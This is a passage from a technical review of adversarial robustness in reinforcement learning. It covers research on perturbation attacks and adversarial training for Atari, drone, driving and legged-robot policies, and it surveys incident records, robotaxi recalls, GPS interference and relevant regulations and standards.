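Adversarial training gave no useful protection against rotation, shifts or changes of perspective. It helped against blur, which barely reduced the performance of the SA-DDQN policy in BankHeist. Blurring mostly removes fine detail, and a policy that has learned to ignore tiny changes in single pixels probably relies less on such detail.

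Nearly all the policies collapse under most of the other changes, so the table can't be used to rank them there. The changes were the same sizes Korkmaz had already used on ordinary policies. Korkmaz also varied the size of four changes (brightness, contrast, rotation and compression) and found that the adversarially trained policies did worse than ordinary ones over a wide range. In one test, adding between 3.1 and 20 levels of brightness to every pixel reduced the adversarially trained policy almost to the lowest possible score and barely affected the ordinary one.

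The brightness result is striking because the smallest of these changes is only about three times the one-level budget that SA-DDQN policies learn to withstand. A passing cloud can change a camera image by more than that. Korkmaz concludes that ordinary training produces more robust policies. The results support this for the four changes of varying size but suggest the opposite for blur.

### Where the sensitivity moves

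An earlier paper, *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021), suggests why brightness became a weakness. Any image is a sum of patterns, ranging from slow ones, such as a change in brightness across the whole picture, to fast ones, such as speckle that alternates from one pixel to the next. Korkmaz searched for the smallest perturbation that would change a policy's chosen action in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. The perturbations for SA-DDQN policies contained more of the slow patterns and less of the fast ones than those for ordinary policies. The training had apparently made the policies less sensitive to speckle and relatively more sensitive to broad, gradual changes.

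All these perturbations were smaller than one brightness level, so they were within the bound used in training. This does not necessarily contradict Zhang and colleagues' certificates, which covered fewer than half of the policy's actions in RoadRunner.

Korkmaz also blacked out one pixel at a time and recorded how far the policy's estimate of its future reward fell. To measure how widely the sensitivity was spread, Korkmaz divided the ℓ1 norm of these falls by their ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). If n pixels mattered equally and the rest not at all, this ratio would be √n. In Pong, the ratio was 49.8 for the ordinary policy and 1.95 for the adversarially trained one, equivalent to about 2,480 and four of the 7,056 pixels mattering equally. In Freeway, the equivalent numbers were about 2,890 for the ordinary policy and 420 for the adversarially trained one.

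With sensitivity this concentrated, a dead pixel or a speck of dirt in the wrong place might do unusual harm. The ratio isn't enough to tell, because it measures how concentrated the sensitivity is, not how strong it is. Blacking out a bright pixel also changes it by far more than the training budget allows.

### From gradient attacks to a false position

The most direct test of whether training against bounded perturbations helps against a real threat used a simulated drone. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) trained policies on perturbations computed from gradients, then tested them under satellite spoofing. The policy receives the positions of the target and moving obstacles relative to the drone, along with the obstacles' speeds. It chooses how strongly to head for the target, how strongly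 to avoid the obstacles and which way to go round them.

Panda and colleagues started from a policy that had learned to fly while an adversary controlled a tenth of each action. They trained it further on false observations, raising the attack budget from 2 to 5 in steps of 0.25. At each step, they adjusted the critic (the network that estimates future reward) so that its errors under the stronger attack had nearly the same distribution as at the previous step. This was meant to keep the policy from forgetting what it had learned. None of the training perturbations imitated a satellite signal.

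In the first test, the drone received a position with a constant offset. The adapted policy reached its target within 500 steps in 99% to 100% of flights, however many obstacles there were. The best of the other robust policies did so in 20% to 24% of flights. The ordinary policy did better than these but far worse than the adapted one, and a policy trained with the SA-MDP penalty almost never reached the target.

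The SA-MDP policy's failure is hard to interpret because the policy trained against a budget of 4 from the start, for at most 100 episodes, and may never have learned to reach the target even with correct observations. Comparing the adapted policy with the policy it started from is more useful. With a false position and eight moving obstacles, the starting policy came into conflict with obstacles more often and less predictably than the adapted versions did, so the additional training seems to have helped.

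Spoofing played no part in training the adapted policy, but it may have influenced which version went into the final test. Panda and colleagues had versions with final budgets of 3, 4 and 5, and chose the one with a budget of 4 for its performance around obstacles. They supported this choice with a comparison that used a spoofed position. "Success" also meant only that the drone arrived in time, so a flight that passed dangerously close to an obstacle could count.

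The second attack moved the reported position away from the nearest obstacle, so that the drone seemed to have more room than it did. The false offset could reach 8 metres, but the attack limited the offset's speed and acceleration, as a spoofer trying to avoid detection would. Most policies still reached the target. The adapted policy's median number of steps was up to 22% lower than that of the best other robust policy. It also had the smallest gap between perceived and true clearance. Panda and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy is harder to deceive. However, the attack grew stronger as the drone approached an obstacle, so the gap may have been small because the policy kept the drone farther away.

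They also offer a mathematical guarantee that robustness will carry over to a new attack if the critic's errors under that attack resemble those in the last stage of training. The proof has a gap because it assumes that two attacks with similar effects on the critic's errors also have similar effects on the flight. The result it relies on establishes only the converse, that similar flights produce similar errors. Very different flights can also produce the same errors, so the case for transfer rests on the simulations.

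### Defences against an attack with a different aim

A policy may also resist one attack within the perturbation bound and fail against another. Fan and colleagues used a budget of 0.10 to attack several defended versions of safe reinforcement learning policies that Liu and colleagues had released. Some had trained under attack or with random noise, and others with a version of the state-adversarial penalty. The table gives the average number of steps, out of at most 300, in which each policy broke its safety limit.

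| Training | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Under attacks that seek high reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Under attacks that seek high safety cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| With random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| State-adversarial penalty, basic version | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Penalty, high-cost version | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Penalty, high-reward version | 31.3 | 13.8 | Left out |

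Training under attack helped on CarCircle but made the DroneRun policy considerably worse than having no defence. On CarCircle, testing only with random noise would have made the three policies trained with attacks or noise look safer than they were. They exceeded their limit for 0.1 to 15 steps under random noise, compared with 48 for the ordinary policy, but for 65 to 72 steps under the new attack.

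The penalty reduced violations on every task, but it also roughly halved the undisturbed return on DroneRun, where Fan and colleagues report 553, against 1,137 for the ordinary policy. They left out one version because it earned almost nothing even without an attack. A drone that hardly moves will not break a speed limit, so a low number of violations can mean that the policy largely fails at its task. Each figure also comes from a single trained policy, so another training run might have given a different result.

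Some policies also did well without adversarial training. On CarRun, policies from a different safe reinforcement learning algorithm drove more slowly and earned 7% to 15% less reward than the ordinary policy. They never broke a limit at attack budgets up to 0.10. At 0.20 they broke one in 29 to 68 steps, compared with 257 for the ordinary policy. At least on this task, keeping further from the limit reduced violations under attack with little loss of reward, and it should also help against errors from other causes.

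A robot's owner might instead try to spoil the recordings the attacker learns from. Fan and colleagues added noise or random behaviour to the 20 demonstrations before building the attack. On DroneCircle, this usually weakened the attack but also made the recordings much less useful for teaching another robot. On DroneRun, the same changes made the attack 2.4 to 25 times as harmful at the two smaller budgets.

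Adversarial training did not protect the surgical policies, which learned by imitation, against the lighting attack by Jin and colleagues, which makes changes outside the ball. This resembles Korkmaz's finding on brightness. In the foam task, images from the lighting attack had a structural similarity to the originals of 0.68 to 0.90 (1 means identical), compared with 0.96 to 0.97 for Jin and colleagues' bounded iterative attack.

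### What it costs robots that rely on images

The strongest evidence that adversarial training can harm a working robot's performance comes from two studies of networks trained by supervised learning. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, built a wheeled robot that follows a person from about a metre away. One network recognises the person's start and stop gestures in camera images, and a second turns lidar scans into driving commands.

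The gesture network was trained with three perturbation budgets, and each version was tested on the robot in seven situations, such as direct sunlight and an operator in a surgical mask. A misread gesture counted only if it wrongly switched the robot on or off.

| Budget in training (brightness levels) | Accuracy on unaltered validation images | Misread gestures on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.4% | 2 |
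| 1 | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 71.9% | 18 |

Accuracy was lower at the smallest budget, but the robot's behaviour did not change. Doubling the budget caused nine times as many errors, although people would still not notice a change of two levels.

For the lidar network, Lechner and colleagues used a broader kind of worst-case training. It guaranteed that the network would never drive the robot forward if certain laser beams reported an object within 20 centimetres. A crafted scan could make the ordinary network drive forward with a large object only 10 centimetres away, but that network was the only version that completed all seven driving tests. As the guarantee became stricter, the robot completed five, then four, then none. At the two less strict levels, it failed only while driving forward, in situations close to those the guarantee covered. Worst-case training can thus cause errors in harmless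 situations that are similar to the ones it guards against.

Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, tested whether newer methods had removed this tradeoff. They trained 456 models for three tasks, with larger networks, different designs and improved forms of adversarial training. In the driving task, the network was trained on recordings of a human driver to predict the road's curve from a camera image. It then steered a simulated car, and each time the car left the road counted as a crash.

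The training recordings came from summer and winter. Lechner and colleagues tested each network in 100 runs each in summer, in winter, in autumn and at night. Nobody attacked the networks in these runs, so the crashes measure only how much the training worsened driving. Most of the ordinary networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash. When training used larger perturbation budgets, up to 8 brightness levels, no network could drive safely even in summer and winter. A large convolutional network and a vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches) came closest.

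Adversarial training made every kind of network drive worse in autumn and at night, and the harm was greatest in autumn. Ordinary training gave the best driving across the four conditions. Training a network to ignore small changes therefore did not help it cope with a new season, though an engineer might have hoped it would.

Their gesture experiments gave more encouraging results. For ResNet50, a standard network, training with a budget of 4 raised accuracy under attack from 2% to 77% but lowered accuracy on ordinary test images from 93.5% to 68.6%. The largest vision transformer did much better when training also perturbed its weights. With a budget of 8, its accuracy under attack rose from 21% to 90%, and its ordinary accuracy from 85.9% to 88.9%. A smaller transformer with ordinary training still had the best ordinary accuracy, at 94.1%.

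Lechner and colleagues conclude that the harm from adversarial training still outweighs the benefit by an order of magnitude. The large transformer is an exception, and they suggest that combining several methods on even larger models might close the gap. Today's vision-language-action models are far larger than any they tested, so the 2022 results may overstate the harm for current robots. But the exception is a gesture classifier, which doesn't have to act on the consequences of its own mistakes, and they found no comparable improvement in driving.

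### Why ANYmal lost so little

The results were very different for ANYmal's walking policy. Shi and colleagues trained it further against a learned adversary, which barely affected how well it followed commands. The policy also coped better with slippery and soft surfaces that were not part of the attack. Several differences in the training could explain the contrast.

One is how often the policy faced the adversary. If it does so in a share q of training episodes, training aims to maximise

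(1 − q) · ordinary return + q · return under attack

For ANYmal, q, the weight on return under attack, was 0.05, so a change in behaviour that lowers the ordinary return by 1 point is worthwhile only if it raises the return under attack by more than 19 points. Lechner and colleagues perturbed every image when they trained their camera networks, so training gave no separate weight to performance on clean images. The crude adversarial training that ruined the Hopper policy attacked half of all steps.

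The budgets also differed in what they let the adversary hide. ANYmal's adversary had to keep to realistic orientation errors and could not alter the joint angles, so the policy always had a good estimate of the robot's posture. The driving network's adversary could change all 23,040 numbers in each image. With a budget of 8 brightness levels, it could erase any edge with a contrast of up to 16 levels by darkening one side and brightening the other. A network that learns to do without such faint edges will also ignore them in clean images. This might explain some of the crashes at night, when the edge of the road is hard to see, but it less obviously explains the crashes in autumn.

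Like Panda and colleagues' drone, which could already fly, ANYmal could walk well before adversarial training began. Starting from a working policy may make it easier to keep ordinary performance, but earlier training isn't always enough. The gesture networks were also pretrained, but to recognise everyday objects rather than gestures.

Reinforcement learning may reduce the drawbacks of training against bounded perturbations, because a policy that learns from reward can change its behaviour so that errors matter less. A legged robot can learn a more cautious gait, and a car can keep further from its speed limit, as the slower CarRun policies did. A network that learns from labelled images cannot adapt this way because each image has one correct answer, so the crash results of Lechner and colleagues may not apply directly to cars trained by reinforcement learning. However, the DroneRun policies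 show that reinforcement learning can also produce excessive caution.

None of these studies varied the possible causes one at a time. A fairly simple experiment could do so by retraining one walking policy several times with different budgets and values of q, then measuring its performance on ordinary and unfamiliar ground.

### Keeping the task solvable

A budget can be so large that no policy could do well under the attack. Suppose a drone must pass an obstacle whose centre is 10 centimetres to the left or right of its path, and the adversary can shift the reported position by up to 10 centimetres. The adversary can report that the obstacle is straight ahead in both cases. A policy without memory must respond the same way to both, and its safest response may be to stop. If this happens often in training, the policy learns to stop even when its observations are correct. With a budget of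 5 centimetres, the two cases never look the same, and the policy can learn to pass on the correct side.

The adversary can make two states look identical if no reading differs between them by more than 2ε. This does no harm if the same action suits both states. A single budget for the whole task can therefore be harmless in open air but impossible to cope with beside an obstacle, where similar states can require different actions.

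One remedy is to limit the attack by its effect as well as its size. The adversary could use only perturbations that satisfy

best return still possible under the attack ≥ α · best return without it

for some fraction α, assuming that returns are positive. If the best possible return is normally 1,000 and α is 0.6, the attack must leave some policy able to earn at least 600. The permitted error then shrinks automatically wherever a small mistake would make the task hopeless. Calculating the left-hand side exactly would mean solving the whole task under attack, so in practice a critic would have to estimate it, and a poor estimate could let through attacks that are too strong.

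Raising the budget gradually is a simpler way to avoid overwhelming the policy. Panda and colleagues found that their drone earned higher and steadier rewards under spoofing when they had raised the budget in steps of 0.25 rather than 1 or 2. They attribute the poorer results from larger steps to sudden changes in the critic's errors, which made the policy too cautious.

Limiting perturbations so that the task stays solvable is useful for training but unsuitable for a security test. A real intruder has no reason to leave the task solvable, and a failed sensor may also make it impossible. The robot then needs to stop safely, which it would not learn from training only on solvable tasks.

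## What incident records and safety rules show

Researchers have shown that many attacks on learned controllers are possible, but not that anyone outside a laboratory uses them. Recall reports, crash investigations and aviation statistics from 2024 to 2026 give some idea of what disturbs automated machines in practice: software faults, poor visibility, hostile crowds and jammed satellite signals. No investigator in these cases has blamed a small, computed change to what the machine observed.

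### Faults in robotaxis

A company that finds a safety defect in vehicles on US roads must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator. Waymo owns and monitors its whole fleet, so its reports often give the date and circumstances of each failure.

The most fully explained fault involves school buses, which other vehicles must not pass while their red lights are flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an August 2025 software release that changed how Waymo's cars predict the behaviour of other road users. A car would stop or slow down for a bus, calculate that it might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on while the stop arm was still out. The cars had evidently detected the buses, since they began to yield to them. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions,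 and had updated all 3,067 cars by mid-November 2025.

Incidents with school buses continued after that update. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining further incidents in Austin from January 2026 and has not yet determined their probable cause. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened another inquiry in November, covering 2,895 vehicles.

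NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in April 2026. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. It took the wrong action despite a correct observation, so a defence against false observations would not have helped.

Waymo has had more difficulty keeping its cars out of closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo says the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It changed the software in June and resumed freeway driving, but eight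 more incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo released another update on 6 November and that three cars entered a coned-off lane days later.

California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the resulting recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. A second recall covered cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of November.

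Earlier recalls concerned more ordinary obstacles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 collisions between 2022 and 2024 with chains, gates and similar barriers. In May 2024 a car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* covers both the driving software and the map. Avride, a smaller operator, had 16 crashes while safety monitors were in the driver's seat. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes cars that changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to stop for them, and reports a recall of 223 vehicles in August 2026.

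It is unclear whether reinforcement learning contributed to these failures. Waymo uses it to train its driving model, but the recall reports do not state whether the faulty component learned its behaviour, or how. The order of priorities that sent cars into construction zones could have come from a reward function or from a rule an engineer wrote.

### Poor visibility

Degraded observations played a part in a series of Tesla crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which Tesla's supervised driving system was operating while glare or something in the air obscured the view. The system relies entirely on cameras. It is supposed to detect when their view is degraded and warn the driver, but in the crashes NHTSA reviewed it did so only just before impact or not at all. Tesla's analysis suggests that a later update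 might have made a difference in three of the nine. NHTSA's preliminary investigation covered about 2.4 million cars, and the agency moved it to a more advanced stage in March 2026.

These crashes support part of the sensor-error view, because working cameras produced bad observations without any attacker. They do not support the usual norm bound, since glare can wash out a whole region of an image. The role of reinforcement learning is again uncertain, because the fatal crash happened in November 2023, more than two years before the release notes that describe an upgrade to the reinforcement learning stage of Tesla's training.

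### Deliberate interference

People have used simple methods to disable robotaxis. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco immobilised cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. A crowd in the city's Chinatown smashed and burned an empty Waymo car in February 2024, and protesters in Los Angeles set fire to several more in June 2025. None of this required knowledge of the cars' software, as sceptics of the norm bound would expect.

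Interference with satellite navigation is far more common. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, recorded 36,253 events between January 2023 and September 2024, or about 57 a day. A separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month. That is more than the official count for 21 months, so the totals depend heavily on what counts as an event. In June 2026, BNN.LV's *GPS signāla traucējumi Latvijas gaisa telpā saglabājas augstā līmenī* described hundreds of disruptions in Latvian airspace.

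Some of this interference is jamming, which blocks the real signal without supplying a false one. Iowa Public Radio's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026) reports that a medical evacuation plane crashed into mountains in New Mexico at night after a nearby military jamming exercise knocked out its GPS. The exercise did not target the plane. Airliners near war zones are also often affected unintentionally, since the armed forces there are usually trying to confuse drones and missiles.

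GPS interference also affects ships. Maritime analysts suspected it when the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah in May 2025. Drones are often the intended target. Ukraine's air force regularly counts Russian drones that lost their way separately from those it shot down, and credits electronic warfare for many of the lost ones. These cases show that attackers falsify and block navigation signals on a large scale. They provide little evidence about learned policies, because airliners have pilots and conventional navigation computers, and most attack drones use conventional autopilots.

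| Event | Policy trained by reinforcement learning? | Attacker? | Small bounded change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars pass school buses | Possibly | No sign of one | No, a fault in prediction and priorities |
| Waymo car enters a flooded road | Possibly | No sign of one | No, the car detected the water |
| Waymo cars enter closed freeway lanes | Possibly | No sign of one | No evidence of one |
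| Avride cars change lanes unsafely | Unknown | No sign of one | No evidence of one |
| Tesla cars crash in poor visibility | Unknown | No | No, the view was badly degraded |
| Crowds block or burn robotaxis | Possibly, but it made no difference | Yes | No |
| Jamming of aircraft and ships | No | Yes, though often with another target | No, the signal disappears |
| Spoofing of aircraft and drones | None known | Yes | Rarely, though a slow drift starts small |

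There is no publicly documented case of anyone maliciously using an adversarial patch or a norm-bounded perturbation against a working vehicle or robot. An earlier search of incident reports by Apruzzese and colleagues also found none.

### What the record could miss

The absence of recorded attacks would mean more if there were more machines to attack. Waymo's recall for collisions with barriers covered 1,212 cars, and its latest covers 4,488. If a fleet of N cars operates for a year, and the record would capture a share d of any attacks, then finding none gives 95% confidence only that

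attacks per car per year < 3 / (N · d)

For 4,000 cars, the upper limit on the attack rate is one attack per 1,333 cars each year if the record captures every attack, or one per 13 cars if it captures only one in a hundred.

Incident records probably capture only a small share of attacks, because companies have to report harm and defects rather than attacks. A standing order from NHTSA requires them to report certain crashes involving automated driving, which is how the agency learned of the case in its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). An attack that makes a car hesitate, miss a turn or stop for no reason need not appear in any record. The order does not cover walking robots.

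Incident data may be incomplete even where reporting is mandatory. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. In aviation, GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, found that the Federal Aviation Administration had no defined means of monitoring every kind of spoofing and jamming in real time.

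Descriptions of causes are also too coarse to reveal a subtle perturbation. NHTSA's recall form has a space for the cause of the defect, which Waymo left blank or marked as not reported in its recalls over school buses, flooding, construction zones and barriers. It did the same in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on cars that wrongly predicted the path of a towed vehicle. The accompanying descriptions give more detail, but "failing to recognize the construction zone" would fit an ordinary perception error, a patch on a sign or an intruder on the camera link.

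Incident databases can lose further detail. OECD's *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis Over AI Navigation Flaw in U.S* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, attributes the freeway incidents to a failure to recognise closed zones. It leaves out Waymo's other explanation, that the cars prioritised the wrong hazard.

To find a small perturbation, an investigator would need the exact input values the network received, not a compressed video of the scene. The investigator could then run the same software on those values and on an independent reading of the same moment, such as an image from a second camera. If only the recorded values produced the bad action, and the difference between the two inputs had no ordinary explanation, tampering would be a serious possibility. None of the published reports describes such a test.

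These recalls can be explained without hidden attacks. The school bus fault appeared with one software release, and the flooded car detected the water. Seven cars made a similar mistake in the Bay Area on the same day, and a shared software fault is a simpler explanation than seven intrusions.

### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is the most direct legal treatment of the subject. It requires high-risk AI systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their working life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in their surroundings, and backup systems and fail-safe plans count towards this. A separate paragraph requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures against adversarial examples, which the Act describes as inputs designed to make a model err. The article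 doesn't specify a norm or a perturbation budget. Providers must declare their system's accuracy, but they don't have to declare the size of the perturbation it can withstand.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as recruitment software, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own approval laws, but the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it adds AI rules to those laws.

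The main cybersecurity rule for cars is UN Regulation No. 155. The EU has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not use it. Under the regulation, manufacturers must run a management system that identifies cyber risks, tests the defences and monitors for attacks after the cars are sold. An annex lists threats to consider, including false satellite-navigation messages and tampering with a vehicle's software or data. The regulation clearly covers an intruder in the data path, whatever the size of the perturbation. It less clearly covers a printed pattern on a road sign, because the pattern does not tamper with the vehicle. Manufacturers must report new attacks to the approval authority at least once a year, but these reports are not public.

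The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) discusses norm bounds in its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, last revised in March 2025. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It counts both small perturbations and physical changes, such as altered road signs, as evasion attacks. The document is voluntary guidance that gives engineers a common vocabulary, and it does not recommend a norm bound for any product.

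ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification published in December 2024, covers AI safety in road vehicles. Under it, developers define the inputs that an AI component must handle, derive safety requirements for those inputs, and assemble evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. It builds on the older standard ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, such as a camera performing poorly in low sun. Both start from the vehicle's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather in which it is supposed to drive.

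The difference from the research literature is easiest to see side by side. A norm-bounded test checks whether

the policy acts safely for every ŝ with ‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε

whereas a requirement based on operating conditions has roughly the form

probability of harm in condition c ≤ r, for every c in D

D is the set of conditions in which the vehicle may operate, and r is the acceptable risk. If the vehicle may drive in fog, D includes fog, however much it changes the pixels. A perturbation of one brightness level matters only if a condition in D could cause it, or if the separate security analysis includes an attacker who could.

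Operators can also meet such a requirement by making D smaller. According to its recall report, Waymo responded to the flooding with weather restrictions and map changes that kept cars away from fast roads likely to flood while it worked on a permanent remedy. It also made D smaller when it withdrew from freeways in November.

The standard closest to the research is ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, which covers formal methods for assessing neural networks. It describes how to prove that a network's output stays stable across a chosen set of inputs, such as a norm ball. It leaves the engineer to choose the set and, for a norm ball, the radius ε.

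## What the results imply for the reliability of learned agents

Few real threats are norm-bounded, but the attacks may still be evidence about how reliable learned agents are. People conclude from them that good average performance does not establish good worst-case performance, that random testing can miss failures that a deliberate search finds, and that a policy trained to withstand one set of disturbances may still fail under others. The support for these claims varies, and the best of it comes from experiments in which nobody falsified the agent's observations.

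### The three-state example

Zhang and colleagues use a toy problem to show how far the average and the worst case can diverge. The problem has three states arranged in a ring, and in each state the agent can either stay or move to the next. It earns 1 point each time it leaves state 1 or stays in state 2 or state 3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so earning a point at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The adversary may report any state as any other.

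Without an adversary, the best policy leaves state 1 and stays in the other two, and it has a value of 100 from any starting state. The adversary can reduce this to zero by reporting state 1 as state 2, so that the agent stays there, and reporting states 2 and 3 as state 1, so that the agent leaves them.

The agent does better if it ignores its observations. The table gives the value of several policies under the worst adversary. Zhang and colleagues computed the first four rows, and the same equations give the last two.

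| Policy | Starting in state 1 | Starting in state 2 | Starting in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave state 1, stay in states 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Flip a fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay 90% of the time | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Stay 99% of the time | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic policy (one that takes the same action whenever it sees the same state) that does at least as well as any random one. Here, no deterministic policy matches the coin-flip policy from every starting state. If a deterministic policy acts differently in different states, the adversary can make it choose wrongly every time. If it always stays, it earns nothing from state 1, and if it always moves, it earns only about 33. The coin-flip policy does better because the adversary's reports cannot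 influence it and it never gets stuck in state 1.

The example also proves that a best policy may not exist, at least among memoryless policies, which choose each action from the current observation alone. Always staying earns 100 from state 2, and a best policy would have to match that. It could do so only by staying at every step, whatever the adversary reports. But it would then stay in state 1 too and earn nothing there, which is worse than the coin-flip policy.

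The last two rows of the table show a milder form of the same conflict: staying more often helps an agent that starts in state 2 and hurts one that starts in state 1. "The most robust policy" therefore has no meaning until someone chooses how to weight the starting states. An engineer who knows how often a machine starts in each state can use those frequencies as weights, and in a finite problem like this one, some policy achieves the best weighted average.

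Memory can help an agent resist an adversary that can alter its observations only within limits. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, studied an agent that tracks every state it could be in, given its past observations and actions. It then takes the action whose worst value across those states is highest. On two small grid worlds and CartPole, most of the protection came from applying this rule while acting, and much less from the values the agent had learned in training. On the simpler grid, however, the rule made the agent too cautious when there was no attacker. It also requires knowing the attack budget and how each action changes the state, which is hard to know on rough ground.

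### The bound on lost value

The consistency penalty in state-adversarial training rests on another of Zhang and colleagues' theorems, which limits how much value the adversary can take away:

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ α · max D( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) ), where α = 2 · [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] · R

V is the policy's value without an adversary, and Ṽ is its value under the worst adversary. D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of actions. The maximum covers all states s and permitted observations ŝ. γ is the discount factor, and R is the size of the largest reward.

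With a discount of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 2 × (1 + 0.99/0.0001) = 19,802. The total value is at most 100, and the policy cannot lose more than that, so the bound is informative only if D is below 100/19,802, or about 0.5%. For a motor command with normally distributed noise, this means that no permitted perturbation may shift the average command by more than about 1.3% of the standard deviation. For an Atari policy that always presses its preferred button, D is either 0 or 1. If one permitted perturbation changes the button in one state, D is 1 and the bound on the loss is 19,802, far above the maximum possible loss of 100.

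The constant α is smaller for tasks with a short horizon. With a discount of 0.9, α is 182 and the total value is at most 10, so the bound is informative when D is below about 5.5%. But a discount of 0.9 gives most of the weight to the next ten steps or so, which last a fifth of a second on a robot with 50 control steps per second.

The theorem's bound is loose, but the actual loss can also be large. Suppose a policy earns a point per step until its first wrong action and nothing afterwards. If the adversary can cause a wrong action 1% of the time, the policy's value falls from 100 to about 50, while the theorem allows a loss of 198. Even so, a policy that is 99% consistent can lose half its value when mistakes are irreversible. The theorem gives a good reason to train for consistency, but it will rarely provide a usable guarantee for a robot.

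### Opponents that win by behaving strangely

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack in which every observation is true, so it is not open to critics' objection that the norm ball contains readings no sensor would produce. The attacker controls only an opponent in simulated games between two robots. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line while a second humanoid tries to block it. The runner observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. It had trained for hundreds of millions of steps against earlier versions of its opponent. The attacker then trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, with access to the runner's actions but not to its network.

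The new blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. The new blocker won 86% of games this way, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

To find out why the adversary's strange posture worked, Gleave and colleagues fixed the runner's view of its opponent at a typical starting position. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the adversary but lost 78% against the normal blocker. The posture had therefore worked through the runner's observations, and the information that made the runner vulnerable was also useful in normal play.

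An unfamiliar opponent alone did not cause the failure. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so a developer who tested the runner only against them would have found almost nothing wrong. The same was true in a sumo game, but in a penalty shoot-out, random and limp opponents won 30% to 50% of the time.

The attack did not always work. In sumo, where a robot that falls loses at once, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents.

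In driving, the strange opponent might be another car. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystanders that take no direct part in the victim's task. They report that the bystanders reduced the victim's success rate by 80% in simulated highway driving and by 40% at a simulated junction. But the bystanders were rewarded for delaying the victim as well as for harming it, so some of the effect may be obstruction that would also delay a perfect driver.

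*When Actions Disappear* (2026) compares targeted and random interference by removing some of a game-playing agent's available moves. In small versions of poker, targeted removals did 2.2 times as much harm as random ones when the game had 50 states, and 4.8 times as much when it had 5,531. If that trend continues, random testing will miss more of the potential harm as tasks become more complex, though even the larger game has far fewer states than driving.

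The case against relying on random tests is strongest for simulated bodies and competitive games. Work on walking robots also supports it. Shi and colleagues trained an adversary that toppled a simulated robot after ordinary push tests had failed to do so. Simple tests reveal more failures in policies that act on images. Slight rotations of the frame ruined the performance of Atari policies, and random patches alone seriously degraded some robot-arm policies.

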